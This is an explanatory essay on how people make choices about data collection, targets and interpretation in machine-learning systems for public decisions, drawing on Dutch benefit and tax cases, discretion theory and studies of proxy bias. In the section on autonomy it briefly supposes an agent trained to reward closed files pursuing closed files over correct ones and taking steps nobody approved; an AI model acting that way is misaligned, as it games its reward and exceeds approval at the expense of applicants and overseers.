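# Human discretion over data collection and interpretation in machine-learning decision systems

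## Where people make choices in a machine-learning decision system

A machine-learning decision system is the data, software and staff that an organisation uses to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment, and whom to investigate. The central piece of software is a model, which turns recorded facts about a case into a number. People decide what that number should estimate, which records go into it, how high it must be before the organisation acts, and what the staff do then. Some of the people making these choices are officials who will meet the person concerned, but many are analysts, managers and suppliers who finish their work before that person applies. Much of the dispute over these systems is about which facts to gather about a person and how to interpret them, two kinds of choice that officials used to make case by case.

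A hypothetical city benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year, and 500 of them contain a serious error, either by mistake or through fraud. Staff have time to investigate 1,000. They could expect to find about 50 of the errors if they chose applications at random, and would find all 500 in half the available time if they chose perfectly. Any sensible way of choosing, with or without a computer, should find somewhere between 50 and 500.

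Amsterdam tried a model called "Smart Check" in 2023. The model used 15 data points to label each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label, according to the municipality's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. The data came from municipal records and included addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. The city hoped for less bias and better results than with its existing way of working, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's overview of the project.

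### From past cases to a flag

Most of these systems use supervised learning, a method for drawing a general rule from past cases whose outcomes someone has recorded. In the benefits office, an analyst would start with the files of applications that staff investigated in earlier years. From each file she would take the features, which are the information the model will receive, such as household size, declared income, and number of earlier claims. She would also take the target, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the investigator found a serious error.

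The next step is training. Each past application has features x and a target y, where y = 1 if the investigator found a serious error and y = 0 if not. A program searches a family of formulas f for the one that minimizes the average penalty for the gap between f(x) and y. The analyst supplies the features, targets, past cases, family of formulas and penalty that the program uses.

When a new application arrives, nobody knows its y. The model applies the formula to the application's features and produces a score. A score of 0.12, for example, is an estimated probability of 12% that the application contains a serious error. The office has picked a cut-off, and the system flags for investigation any application that scores above it. With capacity for 1,000 investigations a year, the office would probably set the cut-off so that about 1,000 applications a year exceed it. A reviewer, the member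 of staff who sees the output, decides what to do with each flagged file.

A score of 0.12 describes a group, and means that roughly 12 in 100 past applications with similar features had a serious error. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a car insurer that charges the owner of a red sports car more because such cars have had more accidents, even though she may be an excellent driver. The insurer could add more features, including one for driving skill, but it would still be judging her by other people whose recorded features resemble hers.

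### Rules, habits and outcomes

People often confuse learning from outcomes with two other things an office can automate. The same chapter distinguishes the three by where the decision rule comes from.

Sometimes the rule already exists on paper. The benefits office might have a limit on savings, and a programmer can write software, without machine learning, that rejects every applicant above it. The programmer may still have to use judgement, because written policy is often vaguer than code can be. She may settle an ambiguity herself, even though nobody asked her to make policy. The software also fixes in advance which facts can count. The chapter describes an assessment for state-provided care in which one field asked about foot problems. Because the person was an amputee, the assessor entered that they had none.

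In other offices, where experienced staff follow habit rather than a written rule, an analyst can train a model on what the staff did. For essay marking, the target is the grade that teachers gave to similar essays; for the benefits office, it would be whether a caseworker chose to investigate. Such a model can even out differences between markers. It will also reproduce whatever was wrong with the marking, and it may produce the same grades using worse criteria. For example, it may reward sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain but which does not make an argument coherent.

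Predicting an outcome, which the chapter calls "predictive optimization", is a bigger departure. The organisation chooses a target to represent its goal, and the data determine how much each feature counts. A college admissions committee traditionally debates how to weigh grades against character or hardship. If it trains a model to predict grade averages instead, the question left to debate is whether the grade average is the right target, and it may not debate even that. Still, an explicit target forces someone to state the aim, which hand-made rules may not do. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work the chapter discusses, studied such rules for allocating housing assistance and found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, for reasons that were hard to reconstruct afterwards. The drawback of an explicit target is that a committee with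 several aims has to combine them into one number.

A model meant to predict outcomes can also end up copying people's habits. Where no objective record of the target exists, somebody's judgement has to supply it, and the model learns to reproduce that judgement. Amsterdam's register entry describes Smart Check as finding which information tended to go with applications that had required further investigation. On that wording, the model was learning at least partly from officials' opinions, because whether an application requires investigation is a matter of judgement.

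### What discretion means

Discretion is room to choose, by one's own judgement, among courses of action that the rules permit. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several kinds, using examples that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise. A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has what Dworkin called weak discretion. He must use judgement because no formula ranks experience, but he has a standard to apply and can get it wrong. Dworkin also used the term for the discretion of an official whose ruling nobody can overturn, such as an umpire at second base. If the sergeant is ordered just to pick five men, he has strong discretion, because the order gives him no standard for choosing. Others could still criticise his choice as foolish or unfair, but not as disobedient.

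A caseworker in the benefits office has weak discretion if she is told to investigate the applications most likely to contain a serious error. If she is told only to investigate 1,000 applications a year, she has strong discretion over which ones to choose. Her decisions not to investigate are also final if no colleague reviews the applications she passes over.

Detailed rules do not eliminate discretion, as the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) explained in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their decisions together become the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended. Rules fail to constrain these decisions partly because the rules are so numerous. Welfare regulations in the United States were so extensive and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively,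 and choosing which rule to invoke is itself discretion. The work is also too varied for instructions to cover, and the public wants officials to respond to unusual circumstances. Lipsky added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. He did not claim that all public employees have equal discretion, and a patrolman handling gun permit applications, for example, may have very little.

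He gives the example of a prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence". The guard has to notice a look and then decide that it was a dirty one. Another guard might have missed the look or taken it for tiredness.

### Finding out, and deciding what it means

Like the guard, a caseworker in a benefits office has discretion first over what to find out and then over what the findings mean. Raaphorst (2017), in *How to prove, how to interpret and what to do?*, interviewed 17 Dutch tax officials who audit small and medium-sized businesses, and sorted 37 of their stories about difficult cases by the kind of uncertainty involved. Four stories were about finding proof, 12 were about interpretation, and 21 were about how to act in the encounter, for example when a business owner was distressed or would not cooperate. Because she had asked about difficult situations, the counts do not measure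 how often each kind of uncertainty comes up in ordinary work, but the stories do show officials facing problems of proof and interpretation separately.

People make choices about data collection and interpretation separately, but not independently. One official suspected a restaurant owner of hiding part of his turnover. He traced an order from the customer's arrival through the servers to the till to find where a sale could go missing, compared the restaurant's gross profits with those of similar businesses, and considered questioning third parties. He already believed he knew what had happened, and he chose which facts to look for based on that interpretation. He also wanted proof that the owner could follow, which ruled out clever calculations.

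Suppose the benefits office has no model, and ten caseworkers share the work. Each receives about twenty applications a week and can investigate two. On average, one of the twenty contains a serious error. This week one caseworker has applications from a cleaner whose declared earnings change every month, a person who left the rent field blank, and a person living at an address where she found an undeclared lodger last year. She can ask for bank statements, telephone a landlord, check another city register or make a visit, but time spent on one file leaves less for the others. She asks the cleaner for bank statements, which show 200 euros arriving each month from a brother. The money could be a gift, a loan, wages or his share of the cost of looking after their mother. The caseworker can ask about that too, but she must then decide whether to believe the answer.

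A caseworker who makes this judgement twenty times a week cannot think it through afresh each time. Lipsky observed that officials with too much work develop shortcuts, some of which go against agency policy but are necessary for the agency to get through its work. Our caseworker will come to look more closely at files with blank fields, irregular earnings or addresses on certain streets. Some of her shortcuts may predict error well, and others may be mere prejudice. Her colleague uses different ones, so two applicants with identical circumstances may fare differently depending on who handles their files. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), based on eight months of observation in an American child-welfare agency, divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb. The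 caseworker is using all three, and she could not easily say which of them made her pick the cleaner.

Unlike software with fixed fields, the caseworker can take into account a fact that nobody anticipated. If the cleaner mentions that her employer pays two months late, that explains her irregular earnings, and the caseworker can close the file.

### The choices in order

People still make choices like these after a model is brought in. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) argues that algorithmic decision support is a human activity from start to finish, and groups the choices under three questions: which decisions to use it for, what process to use to produce the output, and how to use the results. For the benefits office, the choices are roughly as follows, with the target and the cut-off listed under the questions they fit most naturally.

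1. For which decisions? Managers decide whether to use a model at all, and whether it should pick applications for investigation or go further and refuse them.
2. By which process? Someone settles the target, for instance any serious error or only deliberate fraud.
3. Analysts choose the data sources: the application form alone, or tax and housing records too.
4. They choose a time frame and an area, such as the last three years or the last ten, and the whole city or part of it.
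5. They decide what to leave out, such as the months of Covid-19 restrictions or cases that look like anomalies.
6. They merge categories. "Cleaner" and "security guard" may both become "service worker".
7. They pick a method of training and its settings, and someone fixes the cut-off.
8. They design the presentation: a number, a colour, a ranked list, with or without reasons.
9. How to use the results? Managers decide whether a flag triggers an investigation automatically or goes to a reviewer as one piece of information among others.
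10. The reviewer decides how much weight to give it.

Most of these choices are fixed before the system handles a live case, and together they make up its configuration. They are easy to overlook. Meyer points out that analysts often leave them implicit and need not work out how each one affects the result. Many also involve strong discretion in Dworkin's sense. For example, a benefits law will contain some standard for what an applicant must declare, but probably none for whether to train on three or ten years of records.

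Meyer cites an experiment that shows how much such choices can matter. In it, 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction, and a third did not. In a similar exercise, 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans, no two followed the same procedure, and their results differed widely. Unlike these teams, which were testing hypotheses, an analyst who trains a predictive model can try it on cases it has not seen and discard the versions that predict badly. This check helps her choose the method and its settings, but it doesn't help her decide whether the target was worth predicting. It also won't expose flaws in the original records if the new cases come from the same records.

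The first question is which decisions to use a model for. Meyer takes four considerations from the study of automation: what the law requires or forbids, whether a person or a machine does the task better, what each costs, and what the people involved need or will accept. These can conflict. A program can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a person needs several minutes for each, and an organisation cannot calculate how much of that speed it should give up so that somebody looks at every file.

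Meyer concedes that much of this is not new, since earlier decision-support systems, which ran on rules that developers had elicited from human experts, also needed people to specify, maintain and interpret them. The difference, in his view, is that people often cannot intuitively understand the output of methods such as deep learning and must take it largely on trust. People do not always accept the output, and Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system, on average, in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

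Organisations revisit the three questions and do not always answer them in order. How they plan to use the output affects whether they think a system is worth building, and experience with the output can lead them to reconsider that decision. Amsterdam revised Smart Check after tests showed biased results, then ran it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city then returned to the first question and abandoned the system.

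## In what sense a configured system acts on its own

Once the benefits office has configured its system, the system can score the next application, and perhaps flag it, without anyone making a new choice about it. People often call such a system autonomous. They may mean that it acts without anyone approving each case, follows a rule nobody wrote, changes after the office starts using it, or sets its own goals. A system can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another.

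Suppose the office can choose among three systems. The simplest is the fixed scoring model described above, which an analyst trains once and then leaves alone. The second is a variant that adjusts its formula whenever an investigator records a result. The most elaborate is an agent built on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The agent connects the model to tools, so that it can search a register, process the results, select a next step and draft a letter.

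### Four senses of "autonomous"

Whether a system acts without approval depends more on the office's procedures than on the type of model. Even the simplest scoring model acts without approval if its flags open investigations automatically. If a reviewer has to confirm every investigation, the decision to investigate is still hers, whatever software produced the flag. Agents complicate this because one may take forty steps before the reviewer sees its conclusion, and those steps may include actions she never approved, such as sending a letter to a landlord.

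All three systems follow some rules that nobody wrote. The analyst chose to include the rent field, but she did not decide that leaving it blank should add 0.03 to an applicant's score. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, use this to distinguish an earlier generation of AI, whose rules people wrote, from a later one, whose rules computers extract from historical data. With an agent, the office writes some of the rules in ordinary language. A manager might instruct it to ignore small gifts from relatives, but the language model's training largely determines which payments it treats as gifts.

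The fixed scoring model does not change after deployment, so an application that scores 0.12 in March would score 0.12 in June. The office may train a new model next year, but somebody has to decide to replace the old one. The model that keeps learning can give the same application a different score in June without anyone deciding that it should, partly because it learns from the results of cases it flagged itself. An agent usually falls in between. Its language model normally stays the same from one case to the next, but its behaviour can change if it stores notes on earlier cases or if the supplier switches to a newer model.

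Setting one's own ends comes closest to what philosophers mean by autonomy. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes autonomy as deciding for oneself, from motives that are authentically one's own. Neither scoring model sets its own ends. People gave each model its target, and the one that keeps learning revises its formula but never its target. The agent is a harder case. If it is instructed to establish whether an application contains a serious error, it will generate intermediate goals, such as finding out who owns the flat, and these serve the office's end. But if its developers trained it with rewards for closing files, it may turn out to pursue closed files at the expense of correct ones, an end that nobody chose. It is disputed whether the agent would then have set an end for itself in the philosophers' sense.

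In gathering facts, the important difference is between the agent and the two scoring models. Both scoring models receive the same features for every applicant, so neither a person nor the model chooses which facts to look for in each case. An agent might query the housing register for one applicant and ask another about the 200 euros from her brother, as the caseworker did. The facts are then chosen case by case again, but by the agent instead of a person.

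### What the AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines the systems it regulates in Article 3(1). The definition covers all four senses but does not require all of them. An AI system must work with some level of autonomy, have explicit or implicit objectives, and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

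The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, set a low bar for autonomy. A system meets it even if a person types in every input, as long as the system then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The benefits office's model would meet it even if a reviewer approved every flag. Adaptiveness is optional, because the definition uses the word "may". A system must have objectives, but it need not set them itself. They can be implicit, arising from the training data for example. The Commission distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider has in mind.

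Inference therefore mostly determines which systems the Act covers. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes software that runs only on rules that people defined, so a program that rejects everyone above the savings limit would fall outside. But the guidelines include expert systems, even though these draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. The guidelines also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a very common way to produce a score like 0.12, and the wording leaves it unclear whether an ordinary scoring model that uses this method would fall outside the Act.

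The legal label is therefore a poor guide to how much a system does without people. A program that refuses benefits with no human check may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, while a model that only advises a reviewer may meet it.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Handling a case also involves several jobs, so a system can't simply be classed as autonomous or not. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a way to decide which jobs to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, the selection of a decision or action, and the implementation of the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ for each function within one system.

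The benefits office might look like this before and after it brings in a scoring model.

| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The caseworker reads the form and chooses what else to ask for | Software collects the same features for every applicant |
| Information analysis | The caseworker works out what the facts mean | The model turns the features into a score |
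| Decision selection | The caseworker picks two of about twenty files | The cut-off removes about 9,000 applications a year, and a reviewer decides on the other 1,000 |
| Action implementation | The caseworker writes to the applicant and investigates | Software sends a standard letter, and staff investigate |

For the flagged applications, software now finds and interprets the facts, but a person still selects the decision, so an office can truthfully say that "a human decides". Suppose the cleaner's file shows a score of 0.12 and a note that her earnings are irregular. The reviewer can accept or reject the flag, but she doesn't know about the brother or the employer who pays two months late, because no feature records them. If she is allowed to phone the cleaner, she takes back some of the information acquisition for that file. With only three minutes and no phone, she has to rely on facts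 that other people selected and on the model's interpretation of them.

Nobody selects anything for the 9,000 applications below the cut-off. Before automation, a caseworker at least glanced at each one before leaving it alone.

The scales also allow intermediate arrangements. Software could fetch the usual records and let the reviewer request more, or the model could list three possible explanations for the irregular earnings and let her judge between them. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to compare such options mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the new work of coordinating with the machine.

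The model's four functions all concern the handling of cases. It leaves out the manager who chose the target and the analyst who chose the records, so it can show that the caseworker lost a function but not whether anyone else gained one.

### The claim that discretion moves to designers

The best-known answer is that discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Bovens and Zouridis based this answer on two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002).

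Officials in the student grants department of the 1960s knew many applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave women less money, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis, following Lipsky, call this a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials deal with every case in person and any computers only keep records. By the early 1980s the department had become a screen-level bureaucracy, in which the computer proposed a decision and the official could do little except accept or reject it. When Bovens and Zouridis wrote, it was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data, computers decide routine cases from beginning to end, and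 the remaining staff design systems, manage the process, answer questions or handle objections.

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases, front-line officials had discretion because the law left them room when they applied it to a particular person.
2. To automate one step, an agency has to standardise the steps before it. A computer that prints decisions needs fixed categories of decision, fixed categories need fixed criteria, and fixed criteria need fixed information. The room for front-line judgement shrinks each time.
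3. A law does not turn itself into software. Somebody has to choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which processes and databases to connect.
4. These choices affect who gets what, as the officials' choices used to.
5. So system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats, even though they never see an individual case.

The student grants example supports the second step well. On the third and fourth steps, Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the grants system built one interpretation of the travel expense rules into an algorithm, and that the administrative court rejected that interpretation. Evidently the law had not settled the matter for the designers, and their interpretation affected students.

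The conclusion is more doubtful if "moves" means that designers gain whatever discretion officials lose. An official decides one person's case with that person's circumstances in front of her. Bovens and Zouridis themselves say that designers compose general rules, and that this raises questions of political control more than of legality. Some of the officials' discretion also disappeared without passing to anyone else. Before traffic offences moved from criminal to administrative law in 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing had a chance of getting the prosecutor to lower the fine. The law no longer allowed this after the change, and no programmer acquired the power to consider missing signs. Losing discretion in this way can make decisions fairer. *Digital discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018), a review of 44 articles, suggests that replacing officials' discretion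 with computer routines can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

The argument is also limited in scope, as Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge. It fits agencies that handle very large numbers of cases under laws of the form "if these conditions hold, then pay this amount". It fits less well where the law lists interests for an official to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

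### Child benefit and tax returns

Two later Dutch cases show the extent to which computers had taken over routine decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the process for child benefit. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. Its computer prepares an application, the parents check it, and the computer then decides most cases (77% in 2014). Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international aspect and the database lacked the necessary information. For income tax, the computer decided about 90% of the 11 million returns submitted each year. Fraud risk rules selected the others, roughly a million, for an official.

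These systems act without anyone approving each case, but Zouridis and colleagues stress that both rely on calculations that people programmed. They also quote a description of a similar Norwegian system as one that nobody would want to call artificial intelligence.

The percentages count decisions but don't measure discretion. Working out the benefit for a child who was born in Utrecht and has just turned six may never have required much judgement, so a computer could take over most such decisions while officials lost little discretion. The difficult cases are more revealing, because officials still decided many of them but the system's rules determined which ones they saw.

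It is also unclear who holds the discretion that designers supposedly gained. In both agencies the software had grown over many years, as programmers added to old applications and modernised only the outside. Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules, though all written by people, had become "virtually untraceable", and even IT experts could not isolate them from the rest of the process. Formal authority had not moved, since a minister or senior manager still had to decide on any new application or link between databases. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers had no authority to make these decisions, but they proposed the changes and so steered much of the development.

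### What officials keep

Front-line staff may keep more discretion than the designers' diagrams suggest. An official who enters the data can influence the result through what she enters. If the benefits system has one box for "gifts" and one for "other income", the caseworker has to put the brother's 200 euros in one of them, and her choice may decide the case. Zouridis and colleagues accept that officials in legally complex fields can still shape their inputs to get the outcome they want, and they cite research in which inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion. Officials lose this influence when the data come from elsewhere. In the Netherlands, employers' payroll software supplies much of the information for a tax return, and no tax official types it in.

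Jorna and Wagenaar, whose study Zouridis and colleagues also report, went further. They concluded from two Dutch cases that officials kept their freedom to interpret and choose, and that computers had concealed it rather than moved it. Lawyers, managers and policy staff who used to talk to the officials now relied on work instructions and reports from the information system. A report may record that the caseworker ticked "other income" but not that she hesitated. Two cases cannot establish how common this is, but they show that managers might see orderly data and wrongly infer that nobody is exercising judgement. Busch, Henriksen and Sæbø (2018) note in *Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices* that earlier studies found technology both enabling and constraining officials' discretion.

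De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested part of the claim statistically in *Automation and discretion*, using a survey of 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, 82 of whom worked with a new system called INSPECT. An inspector entered her observations, INSPECT generated a verdict on whether the business complied with the rules, and she needed her supervisor's permission to depart from that verdict. This was the opposite of the arrangement at the benefits office after automation, because the inspectors still gathered the facts themselves but had lost much of their control over the decision.

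Inspectors who used INSPECT reported slightly less discretion. The correlation was −0.11, so using the system accounted for about 1% of the variation in the answers, and in the full statistical model the result was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Users also described their enforcement as somewhat more focused on rules and sanctions. Contrary to de Boer and Raaphorst's prediction, they seemed to take more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues, though this result was also significant only at the 10% level. Using the system was not significantly related to how far inspectors explained the rules and weighed mitigating circumstances. Perceived discretion did not explain the differences in enforcement style.

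The survey comparing inspectors who used INSPECT with those who did not is weak evidence that automation constrains officials. It measured discretion with a single question, about whether working with the enforcement policy felt like a harness. It compared the two groups at only one moment, so they may have differed before INSPECT arrived. The answers recorded how much discretion inspectors felt they had, which may differ from how much they had. The survey also included no designers, so it cannot show whether any discretion moved to them.

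Together, the studies support a modest version of the claim by Bovens and Zouridis. In high-volume agencies with detailed rules, designers make choices about facts and categories that officials used to make. Officials keep some of their discretion when they enter data, and some of it disappears. Bovens and Zouridis assumed that somebody converts each vague term into code, but with a trained model, no analyst writes a definition of suspicious earnings, so nobody judges part of what the caseworker used to judge.

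### Choices by default

An analyst at the benefits office asks for past cases, and the export tool returns the last three years by default. She trains the model on them. Ten years of records would have produced a different model, and the office would have investigated some different people. It is not obvious that anyone exercised discretion here.

The office had discretion, since no rule required it to use three years. But a person can have discretion without exercising it. If Dworkin's sergeant, told to pick any five men, lazily takes the nearest five, he has still exercised his discretion, because he knows he is choosing. The analyst also exercised hers if she saw the setting and left it alone. If she never knew the setting existed, she made no judgement that anyone could assess.

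The programmer who wrote the export tool chose three years, perhaps to keep the files small, and he knew nothing about benefit errors in this city. It would be strange to say that he exercised the office's discretion over whom to investigate. With software as old as the Dutch tax system's, it may not even be possible to identify the programmer.

Administrative law suggests a test. Mitrou and colleagues explain that when an authority takes a discretionary decision, its reasons must include the considerations on which it exercised its discretion. This duty applies to decisions about particular people and probably not to a setting in an export tool, but it is still useful to ask whether anyone can say why the office used three years. An analyst who thought about the setting and kept it can answer. If nobody thought about it, the most accurate description is that the office had discretion and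 failed to exercise it, though it may still have to answer for the result.

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe how people who use machine-learning systems can give up choices by default, because they are overconfident or tired of managing every detail. An analyst with ninety settings to check and a close deadline may be tempted to do the same. But if a colleague tells her that the tool can export ten years of data, and she decides to leave the setting at three, she has made a choice.

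## Choosing what to predict and which records to use

Before the analyst exports any records, somebody has to decide what the model should predict. Managers at the benefits office might ask her to find "problem applications". The city's database has no column with that name, so she has to choose an existing column, or combine several, as a proxy for what the managers want.

### Three targets for one aim

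Suppose the database has three outcomes that a model could predict: "was investigated", "was found in error" and "owed more than 2,000 euros". The last one shows whether the city later claimed back more than 2,000 euros in overpaid benefits.

"Was investigated" is the most convenient target, because it is recorded for every past application. A model trained on it would flag the applications that caseworkers tended to investigate, such as those with blank fields, irregular earnings or addresses on certain streets. The cleaner whose brother sends her 200 euros a month would probably score highly because her earnings vary, whether or not people with varying earnings make more mistakes.

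The label "was found in error" exists only for applications that somebody investigated. A model trained on it would flag people who find the form hard to fill in correctly, perhaps because they have several employers or read the language poorly. It would also flag some people who asked for too little money, since that counts as an error. The office could count only serious errors, but it would then have to decide which errors are serious.

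Predicting "owed more than 2,000 euros" would shift attention to people with large payments and to errors that go unnoticed for months. The applicant who left the rent field blank would probably no longer count, because a clerk would ask for the figure before the city paid anything. But the size of a debt depends partly on how quickly the office notices the error. Suppose the cleaner should have declared her brother's money, and the city reclaims all of it. If the office notices after six months, she owes 1,200 euros and the database records no problem, but if it notices after eleven months, the same conduct leaves her owing 2,200 euros and she becomes an example of a problem applicant.

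The analyst might be able to train an accurate model on any of the three columns. Her choice should depend on whether the office mainly wants to recover money, catch dishonesty or keep people out of debt, and on how much it minds investigating people who made innocent mistakes. These are value judgements that the analyst cannot settle from the records. None of the columns records dishonesty, so an office that cared only about deliberate fraud would have to pay staff to review old files and judge what each applicant had intended.

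The same problem arises when an employer wants a model to find "good" employees. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which the user sets how much each of five traits, such as memory and reasoning, matters in a good employee. The user creates two definitions this way, and the program trains a model on each, using real people's cognitive test results. The two models often select very different proportions of men and women. Since users make up the definitions, the simulator cannot show how large the differences are at real employers.

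Choosing what to predict can be hard even for people with technical training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. After a lecture on how design choices can cause harm, groups of students picked a field and described a prediction task. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one. An analyst who chooses to predict "was investigated" because managers want to know whom they should investigate also confuses what happens with what should happen.

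### How the target changes during a project

The people on a project often settle the target gradually, as they find out what data they have. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes this process, based on more than 50 interviews and six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team in the United States. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist. The project they describe was for a company they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

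CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person whom the particular dealer could finance. The task then became matching each person to the dealer most likely to finance them.

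The data scientists ruled this out because, although CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, few dealers told it whom they had approved, and the dealers had little reason to start. The business analysts proposed credit scores instead. American law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. Market research and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The team therefore changed the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

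Even that proved too hard. Many people scored between 476 and 525, a range that straddled the line, and the best models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which side they fell on. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying credit bureau data, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without having it, and they decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

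The change of target would have mattered to borrowers. The matching version would have given nearly everybody some chance of reaching a dealer, while under the credit-score version CarCorp might never have passed on people below 500, even though some dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have reproduced any prejudices the dealers already had, while the credit-score version might have introduced dealers to people they had overlooked. Project managers, business analysts and data scientists all contributed to the choice, but they mostly argued about cost, data and whether the models worked, and did not explicitly debate these consequences. Since the system never went into use, the study shows how the target changed but not how either version would have affected borrowers.

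The pattern seems to extend beyond CarCorp. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they construct targets. The interviewees weighed a target's validity (how well it measures what they intend it to measure) against its predictability, simplicity, cost and ease of use elsewhere. They tended to insist on good prediction but be flexible about validity. One would go ahead only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart disease was hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, though the model's features were closely related to the new target's definition.

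A data scientist can calculate an AUC in seconds, but she has no single number for judging whether "found in error" is a good proxy for a problem application. An office that sets out to find fraud may end up predicting paperwork mistakes because they are easier to predict. Still, Guerdan and colleagues don't regard making do with existing data as mere sloppiness. One interviewee worked with vets through 20 to 30 rounds of revision to define diabetes in animals, checking each version against the clinical notes. Another abandoned a project after finding a flaw that no change of target could fix. These are self-reports from 15 people in two fields, so they can't establish how common such care is.

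### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known measurement of the effects of a poor proxy comes from American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. They compared signs of uncontrolled illness in Black and White patients with the same risk score, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. The two groups should have been about equally sick if the score had measured need equally well for both.

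The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's healthcare. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm scored them as if they were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure does not measure the effect of any particular replacement target. They later developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate.

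An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the bias because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the algorithm predicted its target, costs, equally well for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues detected the bias because they also had data on illness. The later study tested a method for comparing possible targets before building a full model. It compared active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs, and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the target that led to the least bias.

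Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems. The same mechanism could still affect the benefits office. If investigators scrutinised some groups more closely in the past, they will have found a larger share of those groups' errors, and a model could predict detected errors very well while misjudging who makes errors. The office would also find this harder to notice than the hospital, because it has nothing comparable to a blood test for checking applications that nobody investigated.

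### Which records to keep

After choosing a target, the analyst has to decide which past cases to learn from. Using ten years of records instead of three gives the model more examples of unusual applicants, such as a self-employed person with five children. But the city may have raised its savings limit six years ago, in which case some of the older "errors" would be correct today. If she leaves out the pandemic months as abnormal, she also leaves out most of the people who lost their jobs suddenly, and the model will have little data on them when the next recession comes.

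She also chooses which areas' records to use. If one district keeps especially careful files, training on that district alone would give her cleaner data. But if that district is mainly tower blocks full of lodgers, the model will learn what errors look like there and apply those patterns to families in terraced houses across the river.

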